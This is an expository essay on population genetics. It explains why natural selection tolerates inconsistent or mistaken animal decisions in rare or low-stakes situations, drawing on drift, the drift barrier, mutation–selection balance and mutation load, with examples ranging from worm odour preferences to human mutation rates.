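# Why natural selection leaves mistakes in rare and low-stakes decisions

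## What natural selection can register about a decision

Through natural selection, an inherited trait becomes more common when its carriers leave more surviving offspring than others do, and less common when they leave fewer. Selection has acted on brains for as long as they have existed, and choices about food, mates and danger directly affect how many offspring an animal leaves. One would therefore expect animals to choose well, or at the very least consistently.

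Humans and other animals mostly choose consistently between pairs of options. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* (2023) cites consistent choices in primates, birds, fish, bees and fruit flies, and *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* (2025) describes violations as relatively scarce in both human and animal data. But preferences can also run in a circle. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* (2019), worms choosing between two odours at a time preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The experimenters had to search for the doses that produced a full circle, but they ruled out the possibility that each worm had a consistent ranking and the circle appeared only when many worms' choices were pooled.

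In *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments* (2014), Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues list comparable oddities in the choices of people, dogs, honeybees and slime moulds, and ask why evolution would produce them. Some may not be mistakes. An experimenter cannot tell an animal what the options are, so the animal has to learn them by repeated exposure, and *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (2004) warns that this exposure can change the animal's state. A hungrier animal, for example, may have good reason to choose differently. For the mistakes that remain, one answer is that selection acts on a decision only in proportion to how often animals face it and how many offspring they lose by choosing wrongly. When the product of the two is small enough, a poor choice can persist indefinitely.

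Fitness is the expected number of surviving offspring, usually measured relative to the rest of the population. A decision rule is the inherited or learned mapping from what an animal perceives to what it does. If the animal learns the rule, it inherits the learning mechanism. Selection can improve a rule only if individuals differ in it and pass the difference on to their offspring. If every member of a species makes the same mistake and no heritable variant avoids it, the mistake will persist however much it lowers fitness.

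New variants come from mutation, the copying errors that arise when parents pass on their genes. An error in a rule that already works is more likely to damage it than to improve it. Variants also become more or less common by chance, which biologists call genetic drift. If 10 of 20 adults carry a variant that has no effect, 8 or 13 of the next 20 may carry it because some parents left more offspring. Neither mutation nor drift weakens when the better rule has only a slight advantage, which is why the size of the advantage matters so much.

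### Consistency, and what it costs to lack it

In decision theory, coherence means that all of a chooser's choices fit a single ranking of outcomes. Its best-known requirement is transitivity, which means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The worms' choices among three odours violate transitivity because they form a cycle, which no ranking can reproduce. When outcomes are uncertain, coherence also requires the chooser to maximise expected utility. This means giving each outcome a fixed value and picking the option with the highest average value, weighted by probability.

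The money pump is a standard philosophical argument that cyclic preferences are a defect. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with an academic in 1955 who holds an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The academic prefers this to an associate professorship at $5,500, which has less prestige for only slightly more money, and prefers the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000 for the same reason. But the academic prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, because the difference in pay is large. The dean charges $20 for each of three swaps, from the full professorship to the assistant post, then to the associate post, then back to the full professorship. The academic ends up with the original offer, is $60 poorer, and has the same reasons to start another round.

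An academic who foresaw all three offers would stop after the first swap, so Gustafsson rearranges them. The dean now begins by asking for a small fee to leave the full professorship in place and end the meeting. If the academic refuses, the dean offers to exchange the professorship for the associate post, and after a second refusal, for the assistant post. The academic would accept that last offer. Refusing the associate post would therefore lead to the assistant post, and the academic prefers the associate post, so they would accept it. Refusing to pay the fee would then lead to the associate post, and the academic prefers the full professorship even after paying the fee. The academic therefore pays to keep a post they already had, despite foreseeing every offer.

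Bullock and Todd point out in *Made to Measure* (1999) that the money-pump argument against cyclic preferences has no force for an organism if nothing in its environment exploits the inconsistency, or if gains elsewhere outweigh the losses. Gustafsson would not accept this as a defence of cyclic preferences. His book asks whether they are rational, and he holds that rationality cannot depend on the luck of one's circumstances, so the likelihood of meeting a money pump is irrelevant. That likelihood matters a great deal for natural selection, because a weakness that nothing exploits does not reduce the number of offspring.

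Circular preferences can reduce an animal's number of offspring even when nothing exploits them, because at least one of its choices must go against the ranking that would serve it best. Suppose that food X is better than Y by an amount a, and Y is better than Z by an amount b, both measured in offspring. An animal that prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X makes one mistake, of size a + b. An animal with the opposite preferences makes two, of sizes a and b. If the three pairings come up equally often, both animals lose an average of (a + b)/3 per choice, a third of the gap between the best food and the worst, so the loss is small when the foods hardly differ.

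*Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* (2017) reports that a well-fed monkey ranked some foods in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, and that hunger made choices more consistent. Food is presumably worth more to a hungry monkey, so this hints that animals choose more consistently when the stakes are higher. But the change occurred within one animal's life, so it isn't evidence about what selection did to its ancestors.

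### The strength of selection on one mistake

Take two variants of a decision rule that lead to the same behaviour everywhere except in one situation, where the first leads to the right choice and the second to the wrong one. Let φ be the encounter rate, the fraction of individuals that meet the situation. Let c be the stakes, the proportion of an individual's fitness lost by choosing wrongly there. Set the fitness of those with the better variant at 1. Those with the worse variant also have fitness 1 if they never meet the situation, and 1 − c if they do, so their average is

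(1 − φ) × 1 + φ × (1 − c) = 1 − φc.

The selection coefficient, s, is the relative difference in fitness between the two variants. Here it is

s ≈ φ × c.

In *Pleiotropy and the evolutionary stability of plastic phenotypes*, Wang and DuBose (2025) use the same kind of weighting for traits that organisms express only in some conditions. They multiply the fitness in each condition by how often the population expresses the trait suited to it, then add the results to get total fitness.

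The formula is exact for the simple case above and approximate elsewhere. An animal that meets the situation twice loses 1 − (1 − c)² of its fitness, which is close to 2c only when c is small. The stakes also depend on which animal meets the situation. An animal that makes a fatal mistake late in life, after having most of its offspring, loses much less than its whole fitness.

Timing also matters. Suppose everybody meets the situation in a small fraction φ of generations and nobody meets it in the rest. Fitness multiplies from one generation to the next, so the worse variant's long-run average is (1 − c)^φ, which is again close to 1 − φc for small c. The approximation fails when the mistake is fatal. A famine that comes once in a thousand generations and kills every carrier of the wrong rule exerts no selection for 999 generations and then eliminates the variant in one.

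If one individual in 1,000 meets the situation and the mistake reduces that individual's offspring by 1%, then s = 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001. Suppose a million individuals carry the worse variant, and each would otherwise leave two surviving offspring on average. A thousand of them meet the situation and lose an average of 0.02 offspring each, or 20 offspring out of two million.

If the situation stays just as rare but the mistake is fatal before breeding, the thousand carriers who make it lose both offspring, 2,000 in all, and s rises to 0.001, a hundred times its earlier value. The strength of selection therefore depends on how much harm the mistake does as well as on how rare the situation is.

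| Who meets the situation | Cost of the mistake | s |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1% of offspring | 0.01 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Fatal before breeding | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% of offspring | 0.00001 |
| Everyone | 0.001% of offspring | 0.00001 |

The last two rows give the same coefficient, so selection acts equally strongly against a rare mistake that reduces fitness modestly and a universal mistake that reduces it trivially.

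These differences affect how long selection takes to remove a mistake. In the simplest model, where each individual carries one copy of the gene, the ratio of worse to better variants shrinks by the factor 1 − s every generation. If half the population carries the worse variant, selection takes about 4.6/s generations to reduce that share to 1%. This is about 4,600 generations for the rare fatal mistake and 460,000 for the rare low-stakes one. The model leaves out new mutation and chance. With chance included, the low-stakes mistake may never disappear, depending on the size of the population.

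The formula applies only to mistakes confined to one situation. If the same feature of the rule also governs everyday choices, its effects on those choices add to s and may be far larger than its effect in the rare situation.

### Judging a rule by the decisions it meets

An animal's rule covers many situations, and its total loss is roughly the sum of φ × c over those it gets wrong. A rule that makes fewer errors can therefore have a larger total loss. Bullock and Todd illustrate this with two professors who advise students choosing between job offers from two universities. Across all possible pairs of universities, the first professor is right 80% of the time and the second 70%. Students may still do better with the second if the first errs on the pairs that come up most often or matter most.

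If the first professor's errors fall on pairs that make up half of the questions students actually bring, and the second professor's fall on pairs that make up 3%, the first gives correct advice 50% of the time and the second 97% of the time.

Accuracy can also be a misleading measure of a single judgement, because two equally accurate judgements can differ greatly in value. A peahen that correctly recognises a poor suitor avoids a long investment in a bad mate, whereas one that correctly recognises a good suitor avoids only the presumably smaller loss of passing him over. Bullock and Todd conclude that selection acts on the behaviour that reasoning produces, not on the reasoning itself, so unsound reasoning carries no penalty when it leads to harmless behaviour.

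Bullock and Todd looked at frequency first, using the task of judging which of two German cities is larger. The task used 83 cities and nine yes-or-no cues, such as whether a city had a football team in the top league. They tested four procedures, ranging from multiple regression to a rule that checked cues in random order and stopped at the first one that told the cities apart. They then varied how often each pair came up, with the most common pair appearing up to 100 times as often as the rarest, and refitted every procedure to each new set.

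All four did worse when most of the questions were about small cities, partly because the cues came from almanacs. Almanacs mostly record facts that distinguish large cities, since those interest readers more, so the cues were little help with the less usual questions about small ones.

To study importance, they used a simulated forager and a database of 8,124 mushrooms, 48% of them poisonous, each described by 20 yes-or-no cues. The forager's rule was an ordered list of cues, with an instruction at each to eat the mushroom, reject it or check the next cue. Populations of 1,000 rules evolved for 5,000 generations. Rules that scored higher left more copies, and copying occasionally introduced random changes. The environment had four versions. The first gave a point for each correct classification. In the second, edible mushrooms earned points and poisonous ones lost them. In the third, the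 size of the gain or loss depended on the mushroom's smell. In the fourth, called Lethal, a single poisonous mushroom ended the forager's life with a score of zero.

Bullock and Todd collected 93 distinct high-scoring rules, only two of which appeared in more than one environment. The best rules from the first three environments were about equally good at telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, but they differed in which mushrooms they got wrong. All of them accepted a few poisonous mushrooms, which was tolerable in the environments where they evolved but would be disastrous in the Lethal environment. The rules that evolved in the Lethal environment accepted no poisonous mushrooms, and their only errors were the less harmful kind, rejecting about one edible mushroom in ten.

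The simulation is good evidence that selection moves errors towards decisions where they do little harm. It is less convincing evidence that errors survive because selection against them is weak, since every forager met poisonous mushrooms all the time and selection against eating them was severe.

Fawcett and colleagues name that second idea as a possible answer to the puzzle of inconsistent choice. In many situations, they suggest, departing from the best decision may reduce fitness only negligibly, or constraints in the machinery of decision-making may keep selection from reaching it. They prefer to explain many of the oddities as products of rules that work well in changing environments. The negligible-loss explanation predicts that mistakes should collect where φ × c was small over a species' history and be scarce where it was large.

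This explanation is easy to misuse, because anyone can call a decision unimportant after seeing an animal get it wrong. A fair test has to estimate, separately from the animal's choices, how often animals faced the decision and how much it mattered for their survival and reproduction in the environments where the decision rule evolved. The size of a laboratory reward can't replace those estimates.

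## Random drift and the smallest advantage selection can preserve

Avoiding a mistake that is both rare and low-stakes gives an advantage, s, of one part in 100,000, which is tiny compared with the effect of chance on who leaves offspring. Most animals also carry two copies of each gene and pass on one at random, so each generation is a random sample of the gene copies in the one before. New variants are especially likely to be lost by chance because they start as a single copy. According to *The Population-Genetic Environment* (2021), a draft textbook chapter, a new variant with no effect on fitness has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first generation. A 10% advantage, far larger than is typical in nature, only lowers that chance to 33%.

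A surviving variant rises and falls in frequency until it disappears or replaces every alternative (fixation). If a variant makes up a share p of the gene copies in a population of N individuals, the typical random change in one generation is √(p(1 − p)/2N). At a share of one half, this is 0.35 percentage points in a population of 10,000 and 0.035 points in a population of a million. An advantage of s = 0.00001 adds only 0.00025 points per generation.

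Selection can still prevail because it keeps changing the variants' frequencies in the same direction, while random changes partly cancel. In the population of a million, the accumulated effect of selection matches the typical accumulated effect of drift after about 20,000 generations. Drift alone would take nearly three million generations on average to eliminate one of the two variants, which leaves selection ample time to determine the outcome. In the population of 10,000, selection would need about two million generations to match drift, but drift usually eliminates one variant within tens of thousands.

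These figures assume an idealised population in which every adult has the same chance of becoming a parent. In real populations, a few individuals often produce most of the young, one sex may be scarcer among breeders, and numbers sometimes crash. Genes on the same chromosome also tend to be inherited together, so a good variant can disappear because it sits next to a bad one. All of this increases drift, so biologists use the effective population size, Ne, the size of the idealised population that would drift as much as the real one.

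Estimates of Ne range from about 10,000 in some vertebrates to about a billion in some bacteria. In *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*, Liu and Zhang (2021) use 10,000 for humans and a million for the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. The human figure is far below the number of people alive because such estimates reflect many thousands of past generations.

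### The chance that a variant takes over

In the 1950s Gustave Malécot and Motoo Kimura worked out the probability that a variant reaches fixation. Let s be the effect of one copy of the gene, so that animals with no copies, one copy and two copies of the new variant have fitness 1, 1 + s and 1 + 2s. When s is small, a new variant fixes with probability

2s(Ne/N) / (1 − e^(−4Ne·s)).

A neutral variant fixes with probability 1/(2N), because each of the 2N gene copies in the population is equally likely to be the one from which all later copies descend. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the chance of fixation relative to a neutral variant:

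4Ne·s / (1 − e^(−4Ne·s)).

The actual population size cancels out, leaving only the product of Ne and s. For a harmful variant, s is negative.

If a single copy changes fitness by s = 0.00001, then 4Ne·s is 0.4 in a population with an Ne of 10,000. (If φ × c is the fitness difference between animals with two better copies and animals with two worse ones, s is half of it.) A variant that corrects the mistake fixes about 1.2 times as often as a neutral one, and a variant that introduces it fixes about 0.8 times as often. With an Ne of a million, 4Ne·s is 40. The corrective variant then fixes 40 times as often as a neutral one, and the harmful variant almost never fixes.

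Even in the large population, a new corrective copy has only a 1 in 50,000 chance of becoming fixed if Ne equals the actual population size. Selection succeeds there because so many copies arise that one eventually becomes fixed.

### When errors arise more often than corrections

There are usually more ways to damage a working rule than to repair a broken one, so mutation is more likely to turn the correct variant into the wrong one than the reverse. Over a very long time, a population switches back and forth between the two variants. Switches in each direction eventually become equally frequent, because the variant that is in place more of the time has more opportunities to be replaced.

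The frequency of each kind of switch depends on how often the necessary mutation arises and how likely it is to fix. A correction is e^(4Ne·s) times as likely to fix as an error. If β is the rate at which corrections arise divided by the rate at which errors arise, the share of time the correct variant is in place is

β·e^(4Ne·s) / (1 + β·e^(4Ne·s)).

*Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* (2022), the next chapter of the same textbook, derives the version for organisms with one copy of each gene, which has a 2 in place of the 4.

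Suppose errors arise ten times as often as corrections, so β is 0.1. Without selection, the correct variant would be in place 9% of the time. With s = 0.00001 and an Ne of 10,000, selection raises this only to 13%, so the population has the worse variant most of the time even though selection always favours the better one.

| Ne | 4Ne·s | Correction fixes, relative to neutral | Error fixes, relative to neutral | Time with correct variant |
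|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 1.2 times | 0.8 times | 13% |
| 100,000 | 4 | 4.1 times | 0.07 times | 85% |
| 1,000,000 | 40 | 40 times | Almost never | Almost always |

Higher stakes have the same effect as a larger population. The rare but fatal mistake from the earlier example has an s of 0.001, so 4Ne·s is 40 even when Ne is 10,000.

The formula assumes that one variant has usually fixed before the next mutation arises. In a large population, new errors appear constantly, so some individuals carry them even when most have the correct variant.

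### Nearly neutral variants and the drift barrier

Kimura argued in the late 1960s that most genetic changes that become fixed have no effect on fitness. Tomoko Ohta modified this view in the 1970s with the nearly neutral theory, which holds that many of these changes are slightly harmful. Such variants drift almost as if neutral in a small population, but selection removes them in a large one. Biologists call a variant effectively neutral when its effect on fitness is well below about 1/(4Ne), where Ne is the effective population size.

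For an Ne of 10,000, that threshold is 0.000025. A mistake that reduces an individual's offspring by 1% reaches it if one in 400 individuals faces the situation, and a fatal mistake reaches it if one in 40,000 does. For an Ne of a million, the threshold is a hundred times lower, so the situations can be a hundred times rarer. Selection is still weak at the threshold. If mutations introduce the mistake ten times as often as they correct it, the correct variant is in place only 21% of the time.

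The evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch extended this reasoning to traits that improve in many small steps. As a trait approaches perfection, each improvement is usually worth less than the last, until the next one is worth less than about 1/Ne and selection can no longer reliably preserve it. Lynch calls this limit the drift barrier. No known species has an Ne above about a billion, so selection cannot reliably preserve an advantage smaller than about one in a billion in any of them. In a species with an Ne of 100,000, the limit is about one in 100,000. Lynch (2018) therefore argues in *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* that species can differ in the average value of a trait even when selection on it is identical.

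### Evidence from codons and copying errors

Testing this requires traits with very small effects on fitness. One such trait is which codons a gene uses. A codon is a three-letter stretch of DNA that specifies an amino acid, and several codons often specify the same one. Swapping one of these for another leaves the protein unchanged but can slightly alter how efficiently the cell makes it.

*Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* gives an Ne·s of 0.1 to 1 for selection for particular DNA letters at such sites. If mutation had no bias, the formula for organisms with one copy of each gene predicts that selection this weak would put the favoured letter at 55% to 88% of sites and leave worse letters at the rest.

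But the narrow range does not fit the simplest version of the theory, in which a given codon has the same advantage in every species. Ne·s would then be thousands of times larger in bacteria than in vertebrates. Lynch, Trickovic and Kempes (2022), in *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size*, report that s is generally around 1/Ne at about a quarter of synonymous sites in diverse organisms, so the advantage must vary between species. Codons are therefore good evidence that selection near the threshold is only partly effective, but weaker evidence that selection preserves the same small advantage in large populations and not in small ones.

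Lynch and colleagues calculate that the energy a bacterium such as *E. coli* uses on one extra, useless DNA letter lowers its fitness by about one part in 100 million, which is just large enough for selection to act on when Ne is 100 million. In the much larger cells of multicellular species, the reduction is about one part in 100 billion, far too small for selection to act on at their lower Ne. Consistent with this, the genomes of multicellular organisms are roughly a thousand times larger than those of bacteria, mostly because of DNA that doesn't code for proteins.

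Mutation rates provide the most extensive evidence. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so selection generally favours more accurate copying of DNA. But the advantage is small, because a gene variant that improves accuracy benefits only from the harmful mutations it prevents. In sexual species, the shuffling of genes would have separated the variant from most of those mutations after about two generations, before they could do much to reduce its success. The drift barrier should therefore lead to more copying errors in species with a smaller Ne.

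Measured mutation rates range from about one error per 100 billion DNA letters per generation in some single-celled organisms to one per 100 million in some mammals, including humans. *The divergence of mutation rates and spectra across the Tree of Life* reports that rates fall as effective population size (Ne) rises within every major group. Across all the groups, a tenfold increase in Ne is associated with a roughly sixfold lower mutation rate.

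Biologists usually estimate Ne by dividing a species' genetic diversity by its mutation rate. If they overestimate the mutation rate, they therefore underestimate Ne, which makes the two appear negatively related even when they aren't. Such errors are unlikely to explain a thousandfold trend, but they matter more when comparing species with similar mutation rates.

Physical limits on accuracy don't explain the trend either. Per cell division, the human mutation rate in the cells that lead to eggs and sperm is close to the lowest rates known in single-celled species. Humans accumulate more mutations per generation because many cell divisions separate one generation from the next.

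The closest parallel to rare decisions is in the enzymes that copy DNA. One or two highly accurate enzymes do nearly all the copying, while others copy only short stretches, often when the DNA is damaged. *The Population-Genetic Environment* attributes the higher error rates of the rarely used enzymes to weaker selection, since an enzyme that copies fewer letters has fewer chances to make harmful mistakes.

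Some biologists argue instead that these errors are useful because extra mutations help organisms adapt under stress. But the cell's proofreading and repair systems, which also handle relatively few letters, have high error rates even in normal conditions. This favours the explanation based on rare use, though copying damaged DNA might still require a less exacting enzyme.

### Traits with an intermediate optimum

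Many traits do best at some intermediate value, and biologists call selection towards such a value stabilising selection. Lynch and Menor (2025), in *The divergence of mean phenotypes under persistent Gaussian selection*, simulated a trait that depends on between 10 and 10,000 sites in the DNA, each of which either raises or lowers it. Fitness was highest at the optimum and fell on either side along a bell-shaped curve, and population sizes ranged from about 10,000 to 200 million.

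When the optimum lay in the middle of the possible range and mutation had no bias, populations wandered evenly around it. Over much of the range tested, their typical distance from the optimum shrank with the square root of population size, so a population 100 times larger stayed about ten times closer. The average distance was up to a hundred times greater when the optimum lay at one end of the range, because most combinations of genes then fall short of it. Mutation therefore pulls the trait away from the optimum even if it favours neither direction at individual sites.

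The simulated populations did not reshuffle their genes as sexual animals do, and selection at one site interfered with selection at others. In extreme cases this made selection as ineffective as it would be in a population a thousandth of the size. Genetic diversity, the usual basis for estimating Ne, barely reflected this loss. The threshold of 1/(4Ne) is therefore a rough guide, and an estimated Ne may overstate how effective selection on a trait is. Decision rules also deal with the outside world, and Lynch and Menor expect drift to be harder to detect in such traits because selection on them differs more between species.

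### Vertebrates, yeast and bacteria that copy too well

The relationship between Ne and mutation rate is much less clear among closely related animals. In *Evolution of the germline mutation rate across vertebrates*, Bergeron, Besenbacher and colleagues (2023) compared the DNA of parents and offspring in 151 trios from 68 species. Mutation rates varied 40-fold, and species with a larger long-term Ne tended to have lower rates. But the study averaged little more than two trios per species, so chance must account for some of the variation.

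De Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues (2026), in *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type*, found that mutation rates across animals fell within roughly a tenfold range, although generation times varied a thousandfold. They included family-based estimates only if these drew on at least five trios. They consider it unclear whether the drift barrier explains differences within mammals or even within vertebrates, partly because effective population size (Ne) varies much less within these groups than across all life.

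Longevity may also hide the effect of drift, because animals with a small Ne tend to live longer. Zhu, Beichman and Harris (2025), in *Population size interacts with reproductive longevity to shape the germline mutation rate*, argue that long life strengthens selection for accurate copying and repair. A variant that adds a few mutations every year does more damage in a species that reproduces late, which can offset the weaker selection in its smaller population. A flat relationship among vertebrates is therefore compatible with the drift barrier but isn't evidence for it.

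Liu and Zhang challenge the theory more directly. If selection has already pushed the mutation rate down to the barrier, random genetic changes should nearly always raise it. They disabled a DNA repair gene in yeast and let mutations build up in 96 separate lines for about 1,500 generations, repeatedly reducing each line to a single cell so that selection had little effect. They then restored the repair gene and measured the mutation rate. Of 44 usable lines, 19 had a significantly higher rate than the original strain and 13 had a significantly lower one. In ten of those 13, the rate was lower by at least half. These figures come from experiments repeated after Liu and Zhang (2023) disclosed in *Author Correction* that some of the original lines had received a faulty copy of the gene.

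Liu and Zhang also estimated the barrier for nine species. Actual mutation rates were higher than these estimates in all nine, by about 20 times in humans and more than 3,000 times in yeast. They conclude that selection keeps the yeast rate at an intermediate level, perhaps because greater accuracy takes time and energy.

Lynch and Menor reply that stabilising selection doesn't remove the barrier, that populations fluctuate on the less refined side of it, and that better mutants count against the theory only if selection could have spread them. They add that locating the barrier requires hard-to-obtain information about mutations. This reasonably defends the general principle but leaves few precise predictions about any single species. If the yeast estimate is even roughly right, a disadvantage of greater accuracy seems a more likely explanation for so large a gap than drift alone.

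Bacteria pose a similar problem. *E. coli* has an Ne in the hundreds of millions, so any simple change that makes copying more accurate should already have spread through selection. Yet *Antimutator and Mutational Spectrum Effects Can Combine to Reduce Evolutionary Potential* (Green, Richards and colleagues, 2025) reports that when ten related genes were deleted one at a time, four of the deletions lowered the mutation rate, by factors of 1.8 to 4.5. Deleting one of them, *nudJ*, lowered it about sixfold when the bacteria were sparse.

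Green and colleagues do not regard this as a refutation. Bacteria without *nudJ* reached lower numbers in dense cultures, so deleting the gene does some harm, and a gene that raises the mutation rate in the laboratory may not do so in the wild. Similarly, a decision rule may remain imperfect because a better one would require more brain tissue or slow down other decisions, even in a population large enough for selection to preserve the improvement.

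## Mutation load and how many details selection can maintain

Mutation can keep a decision rule imperfect even in a population so large that drift hardly matters. Selection removes faulty versions of a gene in proportion to how common they are, while mutation produces new ones at a steady rate. The share of faulty versions settles at the level where selection removes them as fast as mutation adds them, which biologists call mutation–selection balance.

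In the simplest model, each individual carries one copy of the gene. Let μ be the chance that a working copy breaks in one generation, and let q be the share of individuals with a broken copy. Their fitness is 1 − s and everyone else's is 1, so average fitness is 1 − sq. Individuals with a working copy do better than average, so selection multiplies their share by 1/(1 − sq) each generation. Mutation multiplies it by 1 − μ. The two effects cancel when sq = μ, so at the balance

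q = μ/s.

If s is smaller than μ, no balance is possible, because q would have to exceed 1. Selection then multiplies the share of working copies by at most 1/(1 − s), which is too little to offset mutation, so working copies dwindle until none remain, however large the population is. A second mutation occasionally repairs a broken copy, but repair becomes very unlikely once a copy has several faults.

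Drift can therefore eliminate a useful function if s is well below about 1/(4Ne), and mutation will destroy it if s is below μ. The formula for the balance becomes unreliable before s falls to μ. Bergen (2015), in *Mutation load under additive fitness effects*, describes the equivalent formula for a whole genome as accurate only while s is much larger than the mutation rate.

μ depends on how much DNA the function needs. Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens (2020), in *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, estimate that each functional letter of human DNA has about a five-in-a-billion chance of a harmful mutation per generation. The table uses that rate and assumes that a harmful mutation at any one letter breaks the whole rule. Its two values of s come from the earlier examples, in which one individual in 1,000 meets the situation and the mistake either reduces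 the individual's offspring by 1% or kills it before it breeds.

| DNA letters the rule needs | μ | Share with a broken rule, s = 0.00001 | Share with a broken rule, s = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000005 | 0.05% | 0.0005% |
| 200 | 0.000001 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.000005 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.00001 | 100% | 1% |

Real rules probably erode piece by piece, since many mutations weaken a function without breaking it. But the table still shows why a complicated rule needs stronger selection than a simple one. For the rule that needs 2,000 letters, drift sets the tighter limit when Ne is 10,000, but when Ne is a million, withstanding mutation takes selection 40 times stronger than overcoming drift does.

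### Why mild mutations cost as much as severe ones

At the balance, average fitness is 1 − sq, which equals 1 − μ. The loss depends only on how often the mutation occurs, however harmful it is, a result J. B. S. Haldane published in 1937. A mild mutation spreads to more individuals before selection removes it, and the larger number of carriers exactly offsets the smaller harm to each.

The same reasoning applies to rare decisions. Suppose mutation breaks a rule in one individual per million, and the resulting mistake reduces an individual's offspring by 1%. If every individual faces the decision, s is 0.01 and one in 10,000 carries the faulty rule. If only one in 1,000 faces it, s is 0.00001 and one in ten carries the faulty rule. The population loses one millionth of its fitness in both cases, but a tenth of the animals that face the rare decision get it wrong.

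To find the loss from all genes together, let U be the average number of new harmful mutations in each individual. In animals with two copies of each gene, each gene lowers average fitness by 2μ, and U is the sum of 2μ over all genes. If each mutation multiplies fitness by its own factor regardless of the others, average fitness is the product of (1 − 2μ) over all genes, which is very close to

e^(−U).

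The mutation load is the proportion of fitness that the population loses to harmful variants, here 1 − e^(−U).

The average person is born with around a hundred new mutations. *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance* (Matheson, Hernández and colleagues, 2025) explains how geneticists estimate the number of harmful ones, called U. About 55% of the genome is not dominated by inactive transposable elements, stretches of DNA that once copied themselves around the genome. This 55% evolves 5.7% more slowly than the rest, presumably because selection removes about 5.7% of the mutations there. Multiplying the number of DNA letters in this 55% by the mutation rate and by 5.7% gives a U of 2.1 per person.

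The estimate is conservative because it leaves out harmful mutations in the other 45% of the genome and any mutation that changes more than one letter. Some researchers put U as high as ten.

Bergen calculates that if U is 2.2, average fitness is 11% of the fitness of a person without harmful mutations. If all the harm came from early death, each adult would need about nine offspring for one to survive, or 18 per woman. If U is ten, each adult would need about 22,000.

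### How populations survive the load

Those numbers are relative to a person with no harmful mutations, and no such person exists. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues consider a case where 5% of the genome is functional and each harmful mutation lowers fitness by 1% when both copies carry it. The average person then has about 320 harmful mutations, and the chance of having none is e^(−320). In a population of a billion, the person with the fewest would have roughly 90 fewer than average and a fitness 1.56 times the average, compared with 4.95 times the average for a person with none.

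A high mutation load is not a problem for a population if its members mainly compete with one another. When a habitat has room for a fixed number of adults, that many can survive even if every individual carries hundreds of harmful mutations, because survival depends only on how individuals differ from their competitors. But some mutations kill regardless of competition, for example by disrupting development. Bergen therefore considers it unknown how much competition reduces the load.

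Matheson and colleagues also argue that Galeota-Sprung and colleagues assumed mutations with milder effects than those in humans. Using effects inferred from European genomes and a U of two to ten, they find that two people would typically have differed in fitness by 15–40% in past human environments.

The load is also smaller if mutations act synergistically, meaning that each additional mutation does more damage than the last. Deaths then fall mainly on individuals with many mutations, so each death removes more of them. Bergen analyses a simple version in which every mutation subtracts the same fixed amount s from an individual's chance of survival. When average survival w is already low, losing s is a larger proportional loss, s/w, so selection against each mutation is stronger. The average number of mutations per individual falls from U/s to Uw/s. Average survival is 1 minus s times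 that number, so w = 1 − Uw, which gives

w = 1/(1 + U).

If U is 2.2, average fitness is then 0.31 instead of 0.11, and each adult needs about three offspring instead of nine. Experiments testing for synergy have mostly found weak or statistically insignificant effects. Bergen replies that his model fits fruit fly data as well as the usual one does, because the two make nearly the same predictions until fitness falls below about 0.37. The fly data are therefore compatible with synergy but aren't evidence for it.

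Neither explanation covers harmful mutations so mild that drift fixes them, after which every individual has them. Matheson and colleagues simulated 20,000 people with realistic chromosomes for 200,000 generations. In a representative run, 56,255 harmful mutations and 6,387 beneficial ones became fixed, but the average effect of the beneficial ones was about a hundred times as large. Occasional large improvements can therefore offset many small losses. Offsetting these losses left less selection for adapting to a changing environment, which slowed that adaptation by about 13% when U was 2 and 55% when U was 10.

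### Mental disorders and the size of the genetic target

The mutation rate that matters for a trait is the total across all the genes that affect it. Keller and Miller (2006), in *Resolving the paradox of common, harmful, heritable mental disorders*, used this to explain why conditions such as schizophrenia persist. Schizophrenia affects about 1% of people, genetic differences account for about 80% of the variation in who develops it, and people with it tend to have fewer children.

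Mutation in a single gene can't account for such a common disorder. If μ were 0.00001 and a faulty copy halved the number of children, only one copy in 50,000 would be faulty. But Keller and Miller point out that thousands of genes underlie human behaviour. Mutation–selection balance across these genes leaves everyone with some harmful variants, and people with particularly damaging sets are more likely to become ill.

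Keller and Miller considered two other explanations. One was that the variants did no harm in ancestral environments, which resembles the idea that weak selection leaves mistakes in place. They rejected it because the disorders are so disabling that they are unlikely to have had a negligible effect on fitness in the past. The other was balancing selection, in which a variant persists because it is sometimes beneficial. They argued that this would tend to produce common variants, which geneticists would already have found. They also noted that inbreeding and older fathers raise the risk of mental disorders, as one would expect if harmful mutations contribute. Inbreeding makes it more likely that both copies of a gene are faulty, and older fathers pass on more new mutations.

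If Keller and Miller are right, severe failures of judgement can remain common despite strong selection against them, because many different mutations can cause them. *The Effect of Paternal Age on Offspring Intelligence and Personality* (2014) recounts how Lars Penke and colleagues extended this argument to ordinary differences in intelligence. Even if selection has long favoured intelligence, new mutations in the many genes that affect it would maintain differences between people.

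Several commentaries published alongside the 2006 paper disputed the premise. Mayo and Leach (2006), in *Are common, harmful, heritable mental disorders common relative to other such non-mental disorders*, accepted that mutation–selection balance is probably the main source of the genetic variation, but saw nothing special about mental disorders because type 1 diabetes and endometriosis are also common, heritable and harmful.

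They added that type 1 diabetes has become more common too quickly for genetic change to explain it, so a new environment must have made existing variants more harmful. The same could be true of mental disorders, without evidence that their rates have stayed constant. *High mental disorder rates are based on invalid measures* (2006) questioned whether surveys can distinguish disorders from normal variation, and suggested that true disorders may arise from unlucky combinations of normal variants.

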